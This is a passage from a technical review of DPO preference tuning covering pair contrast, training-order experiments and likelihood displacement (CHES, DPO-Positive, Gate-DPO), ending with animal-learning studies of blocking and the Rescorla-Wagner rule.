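| SFT model | 3.7 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 4.82 |
| DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 | 5.94 |
| Selective DPO | 8.9 | 30.4 | 20.5 | 5.82 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 | 6.17 |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench but scored 3.8 points lower than DPO on Arena-Hard. With Mistral 7B, it outscored DPO on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench and scored about the same on Arena-Hard (10.2% against 10.0%). Pang and colleagues call the improvement consistent across the three benchmarks, which is too strong given the Arena-Hard result.

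Selective DPO also does much worse here than in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, who reported a length-controlled win rate of 24.9% for Llama. The use of a different judge, GPT-4.1, probably explains part of the drop, since ordinary DPO also fell from 18.2% to 9.4%. The change of judge doesn't as easily explain why Selective DPO went from leading DPO by 6.7 points to trailing it slightly. On an instruction-tuned version of Llama, Pang and colleagues measured 3.3% for Selective DPO and 19.5% for DPO, which looks more like a failed run than a fair test of the method. These results are a poor basis for deciding whether to leave out hard pairs or use them for SFT.

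MixDPO is also very sensitive to its threshold:

| Pairs used for SFT | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw |
|---|---|---|
| 7,387 (gap below 0.5) | 14.4 | 36.7 |
| 18,653 (gap below 1) | 6.5 | 25.5 |
| 30,653 (gap below 1.5) | 3.8 | 2.6 |

Moving about half the dataset to SFT left the length-controlled win rate no better than before preference tuning, and the raw win rate much worse. SFT on all the chosen answers, with no DPO, reduced the length-controlled win rate to 0.3%. The chosen answers in UltraFeedback are apparently not good enough to imitate in large numbers, so the SFT stage works only as a short final step.

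That final SFT stage may help for a reason mostly unrelated to close pairs. Pang and colleagues note that it counteracts DPO's tendency to produce overly long answers, which could explain much of the length-controlled gain. A short SFT stage on randomly chosen answers would test this.

In a related test, they swapped the closest tenth of the pairs with the next closest tenth, so that DPO used the closest pairs and SFT used slightly easier ones. The length-controlled win rate fell to 8.7%. It therefore seems to matter which pairs each loss is applied to, but the swap changed both stages at once.

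Pang and colleagues suggest that pairs with small rating gaps do harm because their answers are nearly identical, but their own measurements fit this poorly. In UltraFeedback, pairs with smaller rating gaps tended to have answers that were further apart in the embedding space. They also filtered out the pairs with the most similar answers by CHES score. Keeping 90% of the pairs gave a length-controlled win rate of 8.1%, and keeping half gave 6.2%, both below the 9.4% for DPO on all pairs. On this dataset, unreliable labels explain the harm from small rating gaps at least as well as near-identical answers do.

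### How much contrast is enough?

Even if very small score gaps do harm, the largest gaps may not be best. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B score answers from 0 to 9, then built three equal-sized sets of answer pairs with small (1), moderate (2 or 3) and large (at least 4) score gaps. They used DPO to train the SFT version of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, on each set. The model trained on moderate gaps had the highest average score, 1.29 points above the one trained on small gaps and 5.42 above the one trained on large gaps.

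Pairs with small gaps therefore did better than pairs with large ones in this experiment, the reverse of the result with 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Answer quality may explain part of the difference. A gap of at least 4 on this scale means the rejected answer scored 5 or less, so many of these pairs contrast a good answer with a plainly bad one.

He and colleagues also compared pairs with different chosen scores while controlling the gap. Models trained on pairs whose chosen answer scored 8 or 9 did 9.35 points better than those trained on pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less. When they applied their recommendations one at a time to a training set of 14,000 pairs, using moderate gaps raised the average by 0.45 points, using higher-scoring answers added another 1.36, and choosing prompts on which different models' answers received similar scores added 1.07. So a model that is already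 competent seems to learn most from two good answers with a noticeable difference between them.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) suggests that larger gaps often appear to help, but the gain may really come from better chosen answers. When a developer picks the best and worst of several answers, the chosen answer tends to be better when the gap is wider. DPO learns nothing if the chosen and rejected answers come from the same distribution, but once there is enough contrast, making the rejected answers even worse adds little.

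*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) gives more weight to the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers. Across 21 datasets, the average gap strongly predicted how much the model improved, and the best results required a certain minimum gap. DPO also helped when the chosen answers came from models no stronger than the one being trained, although better chosen answers brought some further gain. The two papers disagree about how much the quality of the chosen answer matters, but both imply that the gap must be large enough and need not be the widest available.

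The developers of Olmo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, based their preference data on this idea. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B made the reasoning version of the model worse. The developers instead used those answers as the chosen ones and took the rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. DPO on such pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2025 maths competition from 57.6% to 62.7%, and on the coding test LiveCodeBench from 67.8% to 75.1%. Some other scores fell slightly, including MATH, from 94.4% to 92.4%. When one batch of pairs failed to help, the developers suspected that both answers in each pair were too good, which left too little contrast. Their interpretation of this failure is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

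D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that always preferring GPT-4 Turbo's answers to Llama's made Llama worse. They saw the same problem with Tulu, whose average on three tests was 29.4 when its own answers could be either chosen or rejected, 23.4 when they were always chosen, and 15.9 when they were always rejected. These results seem to conflict with the Olmo 3 recipe, in which the chosen answer also always comes from the same model. But neither answer comes from Olmo 3, so DPO does not directly make Olmo 3's own way of writing less likely. The two Qwen models that write the answers probably also share many habits, which would leave fewer irrelevant differences between the answers.

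It is still unclear what such a contrast teaches. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained Nemotron-8B with DPO on four kinds of maths pairs: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. The best and worst kinds led to scores only 1.1 points apart, and even training on wrong-over-wrong pairs improved on the base model. Most of the gain therefore came from something other than whether the final answer was correct. A curriculum that sorts maths pairs only by correctness could miss much of what makes a pair useful.

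### Experiments that change only the order

To isolate the effect of order, a comparison must show each model the same examples equally often and change only when they appear. The most carefully controlled comparisons of this kind come from outside preference tuning. One uses ordinary supervised training on synthetic tasks, another uses SFT on maths problems, and a third uses reinforcement learning.

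In *Curriculum Learning as Transport*, Shin and Alvarez-Melis (2026) used 12 synthetic tasks and 33 ways of making them harder. In one task, the input is a string of 32 zeros and ones, and the model has to determine whether the first few digits contain an odd number of ones. The task gets harder as the number of relevant digits rises from one to five. Most of the models were small transformers trained from scratch.

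Their curricula gradually change how often each level of difficulty appears. An invented example with three levels shows how they keep total exposure equal:

| Part of training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Middle third | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Last third | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Whole run | 33% | 33% | 33% |

A hard-to-easy run uses the same three parts in reverse order. A matched run without a curriculum uses the proportions in the bottom row throughout. All three runs show the model each level equally often. The study's "Wasserstein" path moves examples through neighbouring levels, so the medium level dominates the middle part of this example. A simple blend of the first and last parts would make the middle part 40% easy, 20% medium and 40% hard.

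Easy-to-hard training beat hard-to-easy training on the hardest level in 92 of 99 comparisons (33 kinds of difficulty, each with three training budgets). It also beat the matched run on that level, although the averages over all levels were often similar. The matched run did better on easy examples. Order therefore affected which levels the models did well on more than it affected their overall performance.

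Because easy-to-hard training ends on hard examples, part of its advantage on the hardest level may come from recent practice. The gains also depended on pacing. If the curriculum concentrated too much on the easiest level at the start and the hardest at the end, moving between them too quickly or too slowly could make training collapse. Shin and Alvarez-Melis found much weaker effects in tests with pretrained models and real data, which preference tuning resembles more than training a small network from scratch.

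Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, trained three pretrained language models with SFT on the same 20,000 maths problems in different orders. The next table shows accuracy when they sorted the problems by the number of reasoning steps. MATH is the harder of the two tests.

| Test and model | Shuffled | Fewest steps first | Most steps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma 4B | 53.5 | 54.3 | 56.1 |
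| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 59.8 | 65.6 |
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 62.5 | 60.4 | 70.9 |
| MATH, Gemma 4B | 21.7 | 25.8 | 19.5 |
| MATH, Mistral 7B | 18.8 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| MATH, Llama 8B | 18.6 | 21.9 | 20.3 |

Starting with the longest problems worked best for all three models on GSM8K. On MATH, starting with the shortest worked best for Gemma and Llama, while Mistral did best with shuffled problems. Each test used only 512 problems, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about 2 points, and many of these differences could be due to chance. The 10.5-point difference between the two orders for Llama on GSM8K is too large to attribute to chance.

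The better direction also depended on how Jia and colleagues measured difficulty. When they sorted problems by how unpredictable the model found its own answers, starting with the most predictable did better in 11 of 15 comparisons. When they sorted by how much the model's success varied between attempts, starting with the most variable did better in 12 of 15. They also describe the overall pattern inconsistently. They write in the introduction that the reverse order often does better on harder tests, but in their discussion of problem difficulty they write that it does better on simpler ones. The safest conclusion is that order can matter in SFT but neither direction is reliably better.

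They also trained Llama on one third of the problems at a time. For four of five measures, the middle third usually helped most. This result is about which problems to include rather than how to order them, and it resembles the advantage of moderate gaps in preference data.

In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K. Their method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to a problem and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group average. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the correctness reward, so problems of medium difficulty seem the natural choice.

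The researchers tested this with eight answers per problem. One version always trained on problems for which three to five answers were currently correct. A staged version began with problems for which five to seven were correct and moved to harder ones each time accuracy on a separate set of problems stopped improving. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
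| standard GRPO | 64.4% |
| all problems, fixed easy-to-hard order | 65.2% |
| medium problems only | 64.5% |
| staged, up to two to four correct answers | 65.9% |
| staged, continued to one to three correct answers | 64.1% |

The fixed easy-to-hard run is the closest to a pure test of order, because it used the same problems as standard GRPO. It scored 0.8 points higher, or about ten problems on a test of 1,319. The staged version beat standard GRPO in all three runs, but it also trained on a different selection of problems, drawn from a smaller pool. Its advantage is somewhat more convincing, though, because the researchers chose its checkpoint without using test scores, while for each of the other methods they reported the best test score reached during training.

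Accuracy fell in all three runs when the staged version moved on to the hardest problems. Every problem in that stage had at least one correct and one wrong answer, so a lack of contrast within the groups cannot fully explain the drop. Problems can apparently be too hard to help even when they still provide a learning signal. The drop resembles the decline that Gao and colleagues saw with hard preference pairs, although the two training methods get their signal in different ways.

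Difficulty also changed a great deal during training. Of 270 problems of medium difficulty at the start of a standard run, only 56 were still of medium difficulty at the end. The ranking of problems by difficulty was more stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between start and end. A fixed order from easy to hard can therefore remain useful while a fixed cut-off becomes outdated. If preference pairs behave similarly, some that Selective DPO drops at the start could become useful later, but it computes its validation losses before the final training run and does not update them during the run.

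## How near-identical pairs can lower the probability of the better answer

Preference training on a correctly labelled pair can make the chosen answer less likely, even as its lead over the rejected answer grows. This is called likelihood displacement.

The DPO loss can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely, because the loss depends only on that answer's lead over the rejected one. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training on a pair could have two results. In one, the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 4 and the rejected answer's falls by 6. In the other, the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 30 and the rejected answer's falls by 40. Both give a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.31, but in the second the chosen answer is about ten trillion times less likely than before. The probability that the two answers lost must have gone to other answers.

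Real training runs show the same pattern. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked 100 pairs from HH-RLHF while training the small model GPT-2 Medium on them. Between the first and the thousandth pass through the data, the average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for the chosen answers and from −259 to −437 for the rejected ones. A thousand passes is far more than usual, but the average for the chosen answers had already fallen by 33 by the hundredth. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) also reports both probabilities falling in a Qwen model.

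These were ordinary pairs, so displacement is not confined to near-identical ones. Similarity can make it worse, though.

### Why similar answers can fall together

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected answer. A small step of plain gradient descent on one pair changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx k\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx k\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

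where $k = \eta\beta\sigma(-m)$ is the learning rate times $\beta$ times the pair's gradient weight. Subtracting the second change from the first shows that the gap grows by $k\lVert g_w - g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative. But the chosen answer falls whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. For that, the two gradients must point in similar directions, and the rejected answer's must be the longer one.

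Similar answers tend to have gradients in similar directions. SFT can make these gradients differ in length, because an answer to which the model already gives a very high probability tends to have a short gradient.

A shared opening cancels out of the DPO gradient, but a shared ending does not. Suppose both answers begin with the same opening $s$, then differ in one token, $a$ or $b$, and then continue with the same ending $t$. The gap between their log-probabilities is

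$$\big[\log \pi(a \mid x,s) - \log \pi(b \mid x,s)\big] + \big[\log \pi(t \mid x,s,a) - \log \pi(t \mid x,s,b)\big]$$

The ending still affects the loss because the model predicts it after different text in each answer. In the date pair, the training signal therefore comes from the year and from how likely the rest of the answer is after each year. If the update makes the shared opening less likely, both answers become less likely by the same factor, and this drop doesn't change the loss.

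### A three-token example

A small example shows where the lost probability can go. A language model turns the text so far into a vector called the hidden state. Each possible next token has an output vector, and the token's score is the inner product of that vector and the hidden state. The model then converts the scores into probabilities, so that tokens with higher scores are more probable.

Suppose there are only three tokens, the chosen answer is "No", the rejected answer is "Never", and training changes only the hidden state. The gradient of the gap is the output vector of "No" minus the output vector of "Never". This equals (1, 0), so training moves the hidden state in that direction. The last two columns give the initial rates of change per unit of movement.

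| Token | Output vector | Probability | Score | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (2, 0) | 0.1 | +2 | +2.8 |
| No | (−1, 0.5) | 0.8 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Never | (−2, 0.5) | 0.1 | −2 | −1.2 |

The last column is the change in score minus the probability-weighted average change, which is −0.8. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens by 1, as the loss requires, but "No" becomes less likely and "Yes" gains the most. After one unit of movement, the probabilities are 0.71 for "Yes", 0.28 for "No" and 0.01 for "Never". "No" is about 22 times as likely as "Never", up from 8 times, but the model would usually answer "Yes".

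This happens because "No" and "Never" both lie on the negative side of the first dimension, with "Never" further out, so moving away from "Never" means moving towards "Yes". However, the example holds the output vectors fixed. In a real model they change too, and that part of the update directly raises the score of "No". Only experiments can show which effect is stronger.

### Training on a single word

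Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) ran such experiments with real models in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained the model with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the preferred token's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts, along with some of the tokens whose probability rose.

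| Model | Chosen over rejected | Before | Lowest | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | "Yes", a variant of "No" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
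| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | "No", "Never", "Maybe", variants of "sure" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the chosen word, which does no harm. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to words with the opposite meaning. The largest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless, so the size of a fall doesn't indicate how much damage it does.

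These results show that displacement doesn't require long answers, large numbers of training examples or an SFT stage, which other researchers had blamed for it. Here there was one prompt and one token per answer, and displacement also occurred without SFT. The results also conflict with a theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that DPO leaves the probability of a good answer unchanged if the answer never appears in the data. When OLMo learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose, even though "Yes" was in neither answer. In a real network, answers share weights, so training on some of them changes the probabilities of others.

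### Measuring similarity inside the model

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

A higher score means that the answers are more similar and, according to the theory, that the chosen answer's probability falls more. The formula has the same structure as the condition on gradients above, with hidden states in place of gradients. It simplifies the full theory, which gives each pair of hidden states its own coefficient. The researchers found that most of these coefficients were positive and set them all to 1.

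For example, let $H_w = (3, 1)$, so $\lVert H_w \rVert^2 = 10$. A rejected answer with $H_l = (-1, 2)$ scores −11, while one with $H_l = (6, 2)$, which is twice $H_w$, scores +10. Longer rejected answers tend to score higher because hidden states from current models nearly always have positive inner products with one another. Razin and colleagues also use a version of the score that corrects for length.

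To test the score, they took groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from five points between the lowest and highest scores and trained a separate model on each group. In the groups with low scores, the chosen answers became more likely. In the other groups, their probability fell, and it always fell further when the scores were higher.

In their 2024 paper *Smaug*, Pal and colleagues had instead attributed displacement to a small edit distance between the answers. Razin and colleagues repeated their test with pairs grouped by edit distance, adjusted for length. The chosen answers became more likely in almost every group, and the few decreases were small. Edit distance did not predict displacement on this dataset.

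Both papers could still be right about their own data. A small edit distance may well accompany displacement in maths solutions that differ by one wrong digit. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a Polish language model, says that the remedy proposed by Pal and colleagues helps most when edit distances are small. But edit distance does not identify pairs such as "No" and "Never", which have similar meanings but no token in common.

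Edit distance can also flag harmless pairs. If two answers have almost the same wording, $H_l$ is close to $H_w$ and the CHES score is close to zero, near the boundary between a rise and a fall. If the answers are identical, the gradients cancel and DPO changes nothing. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes a pair from UltraFeedback in which both answers are "Female." If the texts really are identical, that pair is useless but harmless. For the date pair, the CHES score alone gives little reason to expect a large change in either direction.

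### When safety training reduces refusals

Razin and colleagues also found a case with practical consequences when they tried to increase how often two models refused harmful requests, which both already did often. Each model wrote two answers to every request. The researchers ranked refusals above harmful answers and used a reward model to choose when both answers were refusals or both were harmful.

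For more than 70% of the requests, both answers in the pair were refusals. After DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%, and Gemma 2B refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Both models also refused held-out requests much less often. The probability had moved from refusals to harmful answers, much as it moved from "No" to "Yes".

The researchers then trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, and the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Adding an SFT term for the chosen answer to the DPO loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than filtering did. Filtering still worked when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusals fell again when they kept more.

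A simpler filter might have worked just as well in this experiment. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have lower CHES scores than pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers, so filtering by CHES probably kept mostly mixed pairs. The developers already had labels for refusals and could have dropped the other pairs without calculating any scores. CHES would be more useful where no such labels exist.

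Displacement also doesn't always need fixing. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement may usually be harmless there. In support of this, Pang and colleagues found that filtering UltraFeedback by CHES score lowered AlpacaEval win rates.

### Protecting the chosen answer

DPO-Positive, the remedy from Pal and colleagues, adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

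$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l) - \lambda\beta\max\big(0,\,-\log\rho(y_w)\big)\Big)$$

In the earlier example, where the chosen answer lost 30 and the rejected answer lost 40, a penalty strength of $\lambda = 5$ subtracts 15 from the margin of 1, which raises the loss from 0.31 to about 14. If the chosen answer's probability stays above its starting value, the penalty is zero and the method is the same as DPO.

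Cho and colleagues object that the penalty does not remove the underlying problem, because training can still reduce the loss by lowering the rejected answer's probability without limit. In the example, a fall of more than 180 in its log-probability would outweigh the penalty. They propose Bounded-DPO, which replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and original probabilities. With equal parts of each, the mixture can never fall below half the original value. So, for a single pair, the chosen answer keeps at least half its original probability as long as the loss never rises during training.

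The next table compares these methods with DPO plus an SFT loss on the chosen answers. The first three columns are from Cho and colleagues, and the last gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates from Pang and colleagues. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

| Method | IFEval, Qwen 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen 7B | GSM8K, Qwen 0.5B | AlpacaEval, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
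| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 | 9.4 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 | 4.5 |
| DPO with SFT loss | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 | 4.3 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 | not tested |

Cho and colleagues ran each setting only once, and most of the differences in their tests are small, but on AlpacaEval, DPO-Positive and the added SFT loss roughly halved the win rate. Different settings may explain part of the conflict, but SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen answers also showed that they are poor examples to imitate.

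An SFT loss can also outweigh the DPO loss it is added to. The DPO gradient has a factor of at most $\beta$, often 0.1, which shrinks as the margin grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, an SFT loss with a weight of 1 is therefore at least ten times as strong from the start, and the gap widens during training. MixDPO avoids this competition by using SFT only on the close pairs at the end of training.

### Weakening the push on the rejected answer

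In DPO-Shift, Yang and colleagues multiply the rejected answer's term in the loss by a number $f$ below 1. They prove that, compared with one ordinary DPO step, this raises the chosen answer's log-probability by an amount proportional to a weighted average of $(1-f)\,g_w \cdot g_l$ over the pairs. If the gradients $g_w$ and $g_l$ point in similar directions, lowering the rejected answer's probability also lowers the chosen one's, so it helps to lower the rejected answer's less strongly. On UltraFeedback, with an SFT version of Llama 3 8B, $g_w \cdot g_l$ was positive for 71.4% of test pairs.

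DPO-Shift reduces the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one. Yang and colleagues recommend setting $f$ close to 1, and report higher chosen probabilities and better MT-Bench results than with DPO, with only slightly less accurate rankings. But a value close to 1 also keeps most of the downward push on the rejected answer. In a later comparison in *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026), DPO-Shift barely reduced displacement.

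Mouiche and Bahi focus on a different cause, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the squeezing effect. Once two answers have diverged, DPO lowers the rejected answer's tokens in contexts that the chosen answer never reaches. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01 in such a context, and the rejected answer contains the last one. A gradient step on the scores to lower that token initially changes the four log-probabilities at rates of +0.17, −0.33, −0.44 and −1.52. Only the most likely token gains, even though the step was meant to lower only the least likely one. Because contexts share weights, the same shift can spread to other answers, including the chosen one.

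Their method, Gate-DPO, weakens the push when the rejected answer is already improbable. It multiplies the rejected term by

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rejected answer's tokens. At $s = 0.30$ the multiplier is almost 1, at 0.10 it is 0.5, and at 0.02 it is about 0.02. A rejected answer that the model might plausibly write still receives nearly the full push. The margin in the loss also grows more slowly, so the chosen answer continues to receive a strong upward push for longer.

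They tested it on Pythia, a model with 410 million parameters, using 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. The table gives average changes in log-probability.

| Method | Lead of chosen over rejected | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Gate-DPO reversed the fall but reduced the lead by about two fifths. Cal-DPO, which trains the implicit rewards towards fixed targets, also reversed the fall, raising the chosen answers by 1.0 in the same test. Mouiche and Bahi also report that models trained with a gate wrote better answers across 32 comparisons covering different models and training losses.

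There may be a limit to how far one should weaken the rejected term. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that learning from rejected answers may help DPO generalise better than SFT, especially late in training. A method that removed most of this learning could remove the displacement but also part of DPO's advantage over SFT.

### Does an easy start prevent displacement?

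No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether the timing of near-identical pairs affects the final probabilities of the chosen answers. Such a test would train on the same pairs early in one run and late in another, keep everything else equal, and compare those probabilities.

Starting with easy pairs could, in theory, reduce displacement in two ways. Easy pairs might move the hidden states of good and bad answers apart, reducing the similarity that drives displacement. They might also give the close pairs a positive margin before training reaches them. If a pair starts with a margin of 2 instead of 0, its first update, and any displacement from it, would be about a quarter as large. Curri-DPO would lose this second benefit because its reference updates return every margin to zero.

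Easy pairs can also cause displacement. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, traces the squeezing effect to rejected answers that are "easy negatives". DPO gives such pairs less weight as their margins grow, but often not enough to suppress the harmful part of the gradient. A curriculum that began with gibberish as the rejected answer would lower the probability of text that the model almost never writes. An easy start could also make the chosen answers in later pairs more likely and the rejected ones less likely. That would tend to shorten the chosen answers' gradients and lengthen the rejected answers' gradients, which makes displacement more likely if the two still point in similar directions.

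Displacement can appear late even without a curriculum. In *ACPO* (2026), another study of image and text models, the implicit reward of the chosen answers rose briefly under DPO, then fell markedly after step 1,000. A short easy phase could therefore look safe only because it ended before the decline began.

The safety curriculum of Kumar and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, it lowered the average token's log-probability by 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO, and the models still gave fewer harmful answers. But every pair contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one, much like the mixed pairs that CHES filtering favoured. The experiment therefore shows that strong suppression need not ruin safety training when the contrast is clear, but it didn't test what happens when both answers are refusals.

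In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) put close pairs last, but they also change how the model learns from them. They count a pair as close if the reference model's log-probabilities for the two answers differ by at most 3, regardless of how similar the wording is. They first train the model on the other pairs with ordinary DPO. For the close pairs, they then try more than a thousand small random changes to the model's output layer and check whether each one makes the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. They combine the results into an update that moves towards the changes that pass and away from those that fail.

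In six trials on a pair with Llama 3 8B Instruct, the chosen answer's log-probability never fell and rose by at most 0.033. The second stage raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate by 1.1 to 2.9 points across four models, but one model's Arena-Hard score fell from 14.2% to 10.5%. Leaving the close pairs out of DPO changed the AlpacaEval rates by no more than about 0.3 points. For these models and this kind of closeness, ordinary DPO on the close pairs did little measurable harm or good, so there is little for a better training order to fix.

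Reward models avoid the problem because they only score answers. Training a reward model on near-identical pairs from the start is therefore safer in this respect than using DPO. As a simple precaution, developers who use DPO can record the chosen answers' log-probabilities as well as the margins.

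## Whether easy contrasts teach the wrong cue

Likelihood displacement is a particular risk when the two answers are similar. When they differ obviously, the risk is that a model ranks them correctly by using the wrong difference. If the better answers are both more accurate and much longer, a reward model can get every pair right by length alone. An easy-to-hard curriculum could then first teach the model to prefer long answers, which the harder pairs would have to correct.

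Psychologists have studied two forms of this problem. In overshadowing, an animal learns less about a weak cue when it appears with a more salient one. In blocking, the animal learns less about a new cue when it appears with one the animal already relies on.

### Blocking in rats and pigeons

Leon Kamin reported the classic blocking experiments in *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning* (1967). Hungry rats pressed a bar for food. Now and then a noise or a light came on for three minutes and ended with a brief electric shock. Rats that expect a shock stop pressing, so Kamin divided the number of presses during the signal by the total for the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.5 means the signal has no effect, and 0 means the rat stops pressing completely.

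One group of rats had eight trials with the noise and the light together. When Kamin then turned on the light alone, their median ratio was 0.05, so they had learned to fear it. Another group had 16 trials with the noise alone before the same eight combined trials, and their ratio for the light was 0.45, about the same as for rats that had never had a shock after the light. With 24 combined trials instead of eight, it was still 0.45. Blocking also occurred when the rats learned about the light first and Kamin added the noise later.

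The rats did notice the light, since their reaction to the noise weakened briefly when the light first appeared. Kamin's final explanation was that an animal learns about a signal only if what follows is surprising. The rats already expected a shock after the noise, so the light added no information. Kamin supported this by making the shock four times as strong when he introduced the light. These rats learned to fear the light, with a ratio of 0.14, compared with 0.36 for rats that had the stronger shock throughout.

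Blocking also depended on whether the rats still feared the noise when the combined trials began. Some rats had four trials of the noise with shock, then 12 of the noise without shock, which removed nearly all their fear of it. These rats then learned to fear the light normally in the combined trials. Other rats had the 12 trials without shock after the combined trials instead. They showed no fear of the light, so weakening their fear of the noise afterwards did not reveal any hidden learning about the light.

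Kamin also saw overshadowing, which Pavlov had described decades earlier. Rats trained with the light and a faint noise together showed almost no fear when they later heard the noise alone, although other rats readily learned to fear the same noise when they were trained with it by itself. Kamin suggested that overshadowing and blocking have the same cause, because the animal learns the stronger cue within a few trials and that cue then blocks the weaker one.

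Vom Saal (1967), in *Blocking the Acquisition of Stimulus Control in Operant Discrimination Learning*, tested blocking in a task closer to a preference pair, where one stimulus led to food and the other did not. For 11 sessions, 24 pigeons could earn food by pecking a pale red key while a tone played, but not by pecking a pale green key while a noise played. The colour or the sound alone was enough to get every trial right.

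Four groups of six birds had different earlier training. The first group learned to tell red from green in silence, though vom Saal dropped one of its birds because it never learned. The second had no training in that period. The third had only rewarded trials with the red key, and the fourth had only the red key, with food on a random half of the trials. The final test presented the colours and sounds in all combinations without food. The table gives pecks during the tone as a share of all pecks during the tone or noise, so 0.5 means the sound made no difference.

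| Earlier training | Reliance on sound |
|---|---|
| red against green | 0.58 |
| none | 0.75 |
| red key, always rewarded | 0.90 |
| red key, rewarded half the time | 0.72 |

The birds that already knew the colours relied on the sound significantly less than each of the other groups did. A strong reaction to colour could have masked what they knew about the sound, so vom Saal also looked at trials with a white key. On those trials, these birds still differed from the two groups trained on the red key, but no longer differed significantly from the untrained group.

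Vom Saal suggests a simple explanation that does not involve attention. Birds that already knew the colours rarely pecked when pecking brought no food, so they made few mistakes that could teach them about the sound. Over the 11 sessions, each completed between 2 and 43 unrewarded sets of four pecks, compared with 49 to 259 for birds in the other groups. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin likewise contribute little to DPO and reward model training.

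### A rule for sharing the credit

In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea of surprise into a formula. Each cue $i$ has a strength $V_i$, and a trial changes the strength of every cue that is present by

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i\Big(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\Big)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is a learning rate that is higher for more salient cues, $\lambda$ is the outcome (1 for a shock, 0 for none), and the sum covers all the cues present. The part in brackets is the prediction error. This is the delta rule from the earlier example with eight units, applied to whole cues. Because the cues share one error, a cue that already predicts the outcome leaves nothing for the others to learn from.

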